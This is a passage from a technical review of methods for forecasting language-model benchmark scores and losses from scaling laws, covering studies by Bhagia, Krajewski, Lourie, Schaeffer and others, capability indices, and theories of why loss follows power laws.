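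The forecasts for both large models were within 2 points on four tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, and two tests of everyday reasoning called PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, with predicted accuracy about 17% too low for both models.

An error in the predicted loss doesn't always lead to a similar error in the predicted score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was off by 11.7%, but the accuracy forecast by only 4.2%. For OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was off by 1.3% and the accuracy forecast by 10.6%. A forecaster who checks only the predicted loss could therefore trust the score forecasts for the wrong tasks.

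Using a task loss is not the only reason Bhagia and colleagues succeeded on HellaSwag, where Gadre and colleagues had missed by as much as 82%. When they used loss on general web text instead, their forecasts were still within 6%. Much of the improvement probably comes from having far more points for fitting the second curve and from using a curve that can level off.

They also propose using fluctuation in the task loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model as an advance warning of a poor forecast. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. But most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is only about 0.33.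 A small fluctuation therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though a large one is still a good reason for caution.

### One curve or two

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue for the direct route. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. Their law has the same form as the direct curve above, with only two constants per benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

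Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The law missed by an average of 1.5 points, and its largest miss was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two-step forecasts from the same runs missed by 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and by 4.7 with a sigmoid. The researchers attribute the difference to errors compounding from one curve to the next.

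Bhagia and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and data, their average error was more than 30 points. But they extrapolated much further than Krajewski and colleagues did. Their two large models took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as their largest ladder model, compared with 6.7 times in Krajewski and colleagues' study, which also left out any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast shows that a direct law can work over a thousandfold gap in compute, but only for problems that the small models could already solve. A sensible forecaster would fit both kinds of curve and test them on the largest ladder models before choosing.

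Krajewski and colleagues report that each benchmark has a minimum amount of compute below which their law's fits are unreliable. The law's constants also depend on the training data. When the team trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, the law still held for eight benchmarks, but scores in code and mathematics stayed near chance. They tested only pre-trained models.

### How often a task follows a curve

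Both of those studies chose benchmarks on which small models show some progress. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues tested, including the 29 that Gadre's team left out of its average. Only 18 of the 46 (the 39% mentioned earlier) improved smoothly, as the usual curves describe. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

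That percentage depends on the models tested as well as the tasks. On the 29 tasks that Gadre and colleagues left out, none of their models with 154 million parameters had beaten guessing by 10 points, so a series of larger models might have revealed a trend on some of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho point out that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a second group's models, which covered a narrow range of losses, but showed a clearer one in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range. The percentage is still a good reason not to assume that a new task will follow a curve.

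The other problem they found is harder to fix with larger models. To compare models trained on different data, a forecaster has to measure their losses on the same validation set, a body of text kept out of training, and the choice of validation set can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on C4 when the validation set was web text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on computer code instead, using the same models and the same CoQA scores, the models trained on C4 reached good scores at the higher loss.

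Details of the test also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve for the second group, which used a different number of answer options. A forecaster should therefore choose the validation set and test format before training the ladder, and use the same ones for the large model.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, which adds another difficulty. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* by following the scores of individual questions through each step of the calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

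The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, this value had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. The testing software then keeps only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to one. After this, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking the model right or wrong according to its most probable option weakened the correlation further.

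Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. For example, a model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If all 0.6 goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. To forecast accuracy, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the probabilities of both the right answer and each wrong answer change with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of wrong answers could differ by orders of magnitude between questions where the right answer had the same probability.

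Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out. This may overstate the difficulty for a large benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues predicted average accuracy on MMLU to within about 1% without modelling the wrong answers. When they used a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, forecasts improved for some tasks, but the error on MMLU rose to 18% and 20% for the two large models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to every wrong option of every question, but have not shown that such curves can be extrapolated.

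### Measuring success rates near zero

Problems without listed options, such as programming tasks, avoid this difficulty, and a model that guesses at random will almost never pass. But a small model's pass rate may be too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu and colleagues measure it with PassUntil, in which the model tries a problem repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice or reached a limit such as 100,000 tries. The estimated pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, so one success in 20,000 tries gives 0.005%.

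Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that pass rates rose steadily with model size, even when they were as low as about 1 in 100,000. From the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's HumanEval score to within 0.05%. But the extrapolation was short. The smaller models included one with 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest used at most about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. On some other tasks, performance accelerated faster than the law allows, which is relevant to whether a skill can appear suddenly.

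If a forecaster stops at the first success, the estimated success rate will be too high on average, because lucky early successes count for so much. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000. Waiting for two successes and estimating the rate as 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of tries, removes this bias. Fitting one curve to the average score on a whole benchmark can also mislead, because a small model may already solve the easy problems every time while almost never solving the hard ones. Hu and colleagues suggest fitting each problem separately and then averaging the predictions.

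Repeated tries also matter when people use the finished model, since someone who can check the results needs only one success. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to predict the chance of at least one success within a given number of tries. They fitted it to HumanEval results with up to 32 tries, then predicted results for more tries and larger models with an average error of 2.8 points. Extra tries shrank the negative logarithm of the success rate faster for models with more training compute, so forecasters can't scale up a single-try forecast by the same amount for every model.

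Sampling takes a great deal of compute when successes are rare enough. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead make the problems easier by showing the model part of a correct solution or letting a stronger model influence its choice of words, and they vary the amount of help. On GSM8K, models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored near zero without help. When shown a solution with half of its words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

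More help raises scores much as more compute does, so a single sigmoid can describe both effects. The forecaster fits the sigmoid to small models' scores at every level of help, then sets help to zero and compute to the planned amount. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of its true value, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the sigmoid method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for standard curves.

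These are the most encouraging results so far for skills that small models lack. But most model families had only five or six members, and the researchers left out cases where every model scored zero without help. The method also needs correct worked solutions or a stronger model, and a forecaster may have neither for a dangerous task.

### Proxy metrics

Worked solutions can also provide a signal without any attempts at the task, because a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probabilities to the right steps when it reads them. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record the probabilities it assigns at each token. From these they calculate ten statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five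 most probable ones. They average each statistic in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare words or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 proxy metrics, which stand in for the task score.

The metrics were much better than loss at comparing models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on difficult reasoning tests, using a combination of metrics they had chosen on other tests. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. In another experiment, they applied the metrics to very small models to predict which of two sets of training data would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. They were right more than 85% of the time, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute. Comparing small models by their test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach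 the same accuracy.

The evidence for predicting an actual score is more limited. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks from early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model. Forecasts from their proxy metric had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute, but the proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. They haven't shown that the curves hold from small models to large ones, which a forecast before training requires. The best metric also changed from task to task, so a forecaster has to choose one without knowing the final scores.

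*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for sigmoid curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But it needs some of the model's earlier scores, so a developer can use it only once the run is under way.

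## Carrying a curve to another architecture or model family

A new architecture, dataset or training recipe can change any of the three constants in the formula L = E + a / Cᵇ. If only a changes, the reducible loss differs by the same percentage at every scale, and the new design saves the same share of compute for a small model as for a large one. With an exponent b of 0.15, cutting the reducible loss by only 10% has about the same effect as doubling the compute. If b changes, the saving grows or shrinks as compute increases. If E changes, the curves level off at different losses, and at very large scale the design with the lower E is better.

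In principle, E depends on the text, not the network, so it changes with the dataset. It also changes with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because long tokens are harder to predict than short ones. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers avoid this problem by measuring loss per byte or character.

### How small models can give the wrong ranking

The losses below are made up. The baseline design has an irreducible loss of 1.70, a reducible loss of 1.00 at 10²⁰ operations and an exponent of 0.15. The steeper design has a reducible loss of 1.10 at the same compute but an exponent of 0.18. The design with the higher floor has a reducible loss of 0.90 at that compute, but its irreducible loss is 1.75.

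| Training compute | Baseline | Steeper curve | Higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.65 |
| 10²¹ | 2.41 | 2.43 | 2.39 |
| 10²² | 2.20 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| 10²³ | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.98 |

The order at 10²⁴ is the reverse of the order at 10²⁰. A developer whose ladder stopped at 10²¹ would pick the design with the higher floor, which ends up worst. The three losses at 10²¹ are within 0.04 of each other, so slightly poor tuning could change the order there too.

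Researchers often express such differences as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old design would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new design needs. In this example, the steeper design's gain over the baseline is about 0.5 at 10²⁰ operations, where it needs about twice the baseline's compute to reach the same loss, and 3.3 at 10²⁴.

### Pre-norm and post-norm transformers

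Lourie and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they studied the choice between two ways of normalizing a transformer, post-norm and pre-norm. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the numbers it received, and normalization rescales those numbers so that they don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through the network. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which rescales after the addition. Pre-norm rescales only the input to each layer's calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and Lourie and colleagues asked whether experiments on small models could have settled the choice sooner.

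They trained models with 4 and 34 million parameters to fit a curve for each design, then checked the curves against models with 134 million. They tried 128 random configurations of pre-norm at each size, and about 510 of post-norm at the two smaller sizes. The search took about as much compute as training a handful of models with a billion parameters.

Pre-norm had the lower loss over the range they explored. When they extended the curves further, the result depended on whether the two designs shared an irreducible loss. If each had its own, post-norm overtook pre-norm at a scale beyond any they had tested. If they shared one, pre-norm stayed ahead and its advantage grew with compute. The 134-million-parameter models could not be used to tell which assumption was right, because both versions predicted their losses about equally well.

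There is a good argument for using the same irreducible loss for both designs, since they learned from the same text. Lourie and colleagues also considered tuning when they concluded that pre-norm was the better choice. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, and many of its configurations stayed at a poor loss even as the models grew, so a developer may never find the settings that would let it outperform pre-norm. Their conclusion matches the field's choice, though they knew that choice when they started.

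### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute various past improvements save and whether the saving depends on scale. They mainly compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They trained models with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

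Under the fitted constants, that small difference in exponents makes the transformer's compute-equivalent gain nearly double with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one, and their curves imply about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Most of the other changes they tested had no such effect. When they undid four later refinements to the transformer, including its position encoding and type of normalization, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

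Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimate that at this scale, all improvements together made training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. The switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both grows with compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

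The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Narrowing or widening the gap between the two exponents by 25%, with the losses at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The statistical intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. Tuning is a more likely source of error. Gundlach and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, trying eight values at each size, whereas Lourie and colleagues needed hundreds of configurations to get an accurate law from small transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning could change the LSTM's slope.

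A more recent case is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted its gain as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites higher estimates from two studies, a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. In both studies the gain rises with compute, but the higher estimate is for the smaller amount of compute, so the studies disagree about the size of the gain.

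Some changes become less useful with scale, while others may become more useful. Forethought cites research that found filtering the training data helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward. It considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

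Testing at a single small size can make a valuable change look worthless, or a harmful one look useful. Measuring the gain at three or more sizes would at least show whether it is changing. If the gain rises with size, the small-scale figure is probably too low for the planned model.

### Davidson's account of how much this matters

Scale-dependent gains also affect estimates of how fast AI could improve without more hardware. A software intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Many models of this scenario depend on a ratio:

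r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In these models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. Researchers estimate r from past progress, which occurred while training compute was growing quickly.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes rather than from a steady supply of new ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also separates compute-dependent algorithms from compute-independent ones. If past gains needed growing compute, past estimates of r are too high for a period when compute is constant. Using an earlier and larger set of estimates from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled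 only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ operations.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of this argument but thinks the effect is small. The size of the bias depends on how much compute grows between discovering an algorithm and measuring its gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the one before it, so compute has little time to grow.

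In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is about 3.3. The company can remove the bias by using the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 scale. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

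The transformer's advantage over the LSTM gives a rough check on this reasoning. With Gundlach and colleagues' constants, a threefold rise in compute increases the measured gain by about 36%, while a thousandfold rise multiplies it by about 7. Comparing successive models therefore removes most of the bias, even for one of the most scale-dependent changes known. But Davidson does not know how companies actually make these measurements, and asks them to publish the data. His argument is also less reassuring for someone forecasting a single large model from a ladder, because compute may rise a thousandfold between the small test and the final run.

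### Whether equal loss means equal skill

A new loss curve is only half of what a forecaster needs, because the curve that converts loss into a task score may have changed too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what changes it, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or on the correct answers to test questions, and fitted this formula:

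L₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

L₁ and L₂ are the same model's losses on the two sets, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on each, and K and k are fitted constants. The formula follows if both reducible losses are power laws in the same quantities. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the new models fell on the old curve.

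Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal. The tokenizer had little effect, and model size, context length and learning rate had almost none. The curve barely moved even after a switch from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which keeps a compact running summary of earlier tokens instead of looking back at each one. The table shows results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, and the Pile is a mixed collection, used here without its copyrighted parts.

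| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text, but they do much worse on the test answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. A forecaster who used a curve from one dataset to convert a loss from the other would not even rank the models correctly. Within each dataset, the two architectures differ by at most 0.16.

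The match is less close on individual tasks. When both were trained on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy was 0.46 lower than Llama's, and the difference was similar for a slightly smaller pair of models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured skill only by the loss on correct answers, but accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Lourie and colleagues partly address this by plotting accuracy against loss for pre-norm and post-norm models trained on the same data. On each of several tasks, the points for both designs followed one trend.

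A developer who changes the architecture but keeps the data can probably reuse the old conversion from loss to score, after checking that it holds for a few small models. If the data changes, the developer has to fit both curves again. This is common because new model families usually come with new data.

### Capability indices built from public models

Someone who cannot train a ladder can use models that other people have already trained. These models differ in data, architecture and recipe, so they don't share one curve from compute to score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, get around this by putting a small set of general capabilities between the two:

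S = u × log C + v

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · S + α

S is a short list of numbers describing a model's capabilities, and C is the model's training compute. Each model family has its own constants u and v, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. p is the score on the task of interest, from 0 to 1, and β · S is a weighted sum of the capabilities. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.

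To find S, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component was close to an overall average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together explained about 97%.

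Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, it rose by 0.52 for Llama-2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older family. On those lines, an OPT model trained with 10²³ operations has about the same first component as a Llama-2 model trained with 3 × 10²². Because the slopes differ, the efficiency gap between the families changes with scale.

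To forecast a model from a new family, a developer would test a few small members on the standard benchmarks, fit u and v, and extend S to the planned compute. The second formula then gives the task score. Its constants come from other families, so the developer's small models don't need to succeed at the task at all. Ruan and colleagues report that a formula fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, that is, on tasks that take many steps. GPT-4 was left out of the fit, but it already existed, so this didn't test the formula on a future model.

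The method assumes that two models with the same S will get the same score on a new task, whatever family they come from. This is a strong assumption, because training data changes the relation between loss and skill. Unlike loss, benchmark scores reflect some of these effects, but only on the skills they test. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data, the model could have a high S but little knowledge of virology. Training on the benchmark questions would raise S without improving the skills they test.

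Principal component analysis also needs nearly every model to have taken nearly every test. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can handle gaps. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(A − d)))

A is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and k sets how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With k = 1.5, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has about an 82% chance, and someone one unit below has about an 18% chance.

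The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, applies this idea to AI models, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions and the benchmark score in place of p. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests, so it can continue after old benchmarks become too easy. Its zero point and units are arbitrary. For example, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The index's builders therefore have to set the zero point and units by convention, for instance by assigning values to two well-known models.

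A forecaster can plot such an index against compute or release date, extend the trend, and use a benchmark's difficulty and slope to convert the projected index into a score on that benchmark. Anthropic uses an index to look for breaks in the trend. But using a single number means assuming that models differ only in overall ability, so two models with the same index should score the same as each other on every benchmark. About a fifth of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' data did not fit this assumption, and a dangerous skill could easily be part of that fifth.

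### Fitting the upper boundary

Indices and average curves describe typical models, but a forecaster worried about a threshold needs to know how good the best ones can get. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below at each level of pre-training compute:

q(C) = y₀ + H / (1 + exp(−(a + b log C)))

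This is a sigmoid that rises from y₀ to y₀ + H, with a and b setting its position and steepness. The fitting program penalizes the curve 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above one, so that the curve follows the top of the data instead of the middle. Zhang and colleagues prefer this boundary to the maximum score because a few outliers could distort the maximum.

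Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using three such pairs of periods up to March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where too many later models scored above the boundary. They then tested about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026. The old boundary still mostly fit except in mathematics, where the new boundary was higher, mainly for models with the most compute.

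These results are less reassuring for forecasts of larger models. The tests between periods covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so they show how well a boundary lasts over time but not at greater scale. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. The curve missed the intended share of models by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

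The method assumes that later developers won't have a much better recipe than those used for the models in the data, an assumption that failed for mathematics. As post-training improved, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5, where post-training adds much more.

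## Checking what theory supports extending the curve

Forecasters chose all the formulas so far because they fitted earlier models. A good fit doesn't explain why a model that takes a thousand times more compute should fall on the same line. A theory might explain this if it showed why loss follows a power law, what sets the exponent, and when the curve stops holding. The source of the exponent also determines when a forecaster can reuse it. A forecaster needs a new ladder for a new dataset if the exponent comes from the training text. If it comes from the network, the old exponent should still hold on a new dataset, and a change of architecture is the bigger risk.

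Most theories explain the curve by properties of the training data. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a leading hypothesis that text contains power laws and that a network inherits them by learning the text. It also warns that the exponents aren't necessarily universal, and that the curve's form may be an artefact of fitting formulas that are too restrictive. A newer group of theories, mostly from 2025 and 2026, explains the curve by properties of the network.

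### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a piece completely or not at all. A piece might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Some pieces help to predict many tokens and others very few, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that the frequencies follow a power law. If pₖ is the share of tokens that depend on the k-th most common piece, then

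pₖ ∝ 1 / kᵅ⁺¹

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the loss on a token is b when the network lacks the piece it needs and a when it has it. After learning the first n pieces, the network has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose piece is still missing. Adding up the tail of a power law lowers its exponent by one, so this share is roughly proportional to 1 / nᵅ. The result is a power law plus a constant, the usual form of a loss curve.

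With α = 1, for example, the tenth piece is needed a hundredth as often as the first. A network that has learned 10 pieces lacks the right one for 5.8% of tokens. That share falls to 0.6% with 100 pieces and 0.06% with 1,000.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for size is α. If the network must also see a fixed number of examples to learn each piece, it needs more text to learn rarer pieces. In the example, piece 100 is a hundred times rarer than piece 10, so learning ten times as many pieces takes a hundred times as much text. In general, the exponent for data is α / (α + 1), which is always smaller than the exponent for size.

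Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input named a subtask and gave 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among that subtask's three chosen bits was odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, although the network learned each subtask suddenly. The theory's exponents were only roughly right. Loss fell with training steps at an exponent of 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

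The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of seven models from Pythia, a public family trained on the Pile. They found a size exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller models, but the largest did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, a plot of the pieces' frequencies on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. To estimate the frequencies, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped tokens for which training would adjust the same parameters in the same way, assuming these tokens rely on the same skill. The group sizes had a slope of −1.24.

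The method is too imprecise for this apparent match to be a real test. Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The exponent of 0.083 also comes from a fit that leaves out the irreducible loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the same losses with an irreducible term and got an exponent nearly twice as large. That would make the expected slope about −1.16, and the measured slope is compatible with both expected values.

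Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually, across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that several pieces can help predict one token, but they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops they saw could be noise.

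Comparing the exponents for size and data gives a better check, and the quantization model does badly on it. From Chinchilla's published size exponent of 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the published 0.28. But in the corrected refit, the data exponent (0.37) is larger than the size exponent (0.35), which the model doesn't allow. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal, and reports that this seems closer to published results.

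### Cutting a smooth surface into pieces

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains scaling without assuming separate skills. It treats the inputs as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions, called a manifold. The surface of a ball has two dimensions, and the surface for text would have many more. In this account, the network divides the surface into small regions and fits a simple function to each.

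With N parameters the network can handle about N regions, so the width s of each region is proportional to 1 / N^(1/d). If the network fits a flat patch to each region of a smoothly curved function, the patch is off by an amount proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of that error, so it is proportional to s⁴:

L − E ∝ 1 / N^(4/d)

In ten dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many parameters and reduces the loss by a factor of 16, so the exponent is 0.4. This is only a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with a simple structure could be easier to learn.

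This theory explains why the curve might continue for so long. Halving the width of the regions is a modest change, and there is no reason to expect the network to behave very differently afterwards. When d is large, halving the width takes an increase of many orders of magnitude in model size, so a large d would explain both the slow progress and the long straight line.

Sharma and Kaplan also describe three ways the line could end. The text may run out, so that a larger model starts to memorise it. The loss may approach its irreducible level. Or the surface may have a thickness, like a pancake, that only a very large model can resolve. That model would suddenly have more dimensions to fit, and progress would slow down in a way that could not be predicted from a ladder of small models.

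The formula worked well in experiments where Sharma and Kaplan set the number of dimensions themselves, by training networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs. It worked poorly for language, where Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions but measurements inside a GPT-type model gave at least 90. The mismatch is larger with an exponent for the reducible loss, which is what the theory describes, because Chinchilla's 0.34 implies only about 12 dimensions. The lower bound on the exponent still holds, but at 0.04 it is too far below 0.34 to help with a forecast.

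In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to training data and distinguished two cases. When a developer increases the scarcer resource, whether model size or training data, while the other is plentiful, the exponent depends on the data, as above. When the developer increases the plentiful resource instead, the loss approaches a limit set by the scarce one, and the remaining gap shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the data or architecture. (For model size, this exponent applies to the network's width.) A forecaster who holds one resource fixed and increases the other far past the bottleneck could therefore measure a steep slope that doesn't apply when both grow together.

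Bahri and colleagues also changed the data in image-classification experiments. Merging the categories into broader ones did not change the exponent, but switching to another dataset or adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This is fairly direct evidence that data can set an exponent, though only for images. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that text consists of discrete tokens and has no obvious smooth surface to divide.

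### Predicting the exponent from statistics of the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by working with tokens directly. It predicts the exponent for training data from two properties of the text, each of which follows a power law.

One property is how much extra context helps. Let H(n) be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls towards its limit in proportion to 1 / n^γ. The other property is how strongly tokens are correlated when they are n places apart, which falls in proportion to 1 / n^β. (This β describes the text and is not the data exponent in Chinchilla's formula.)

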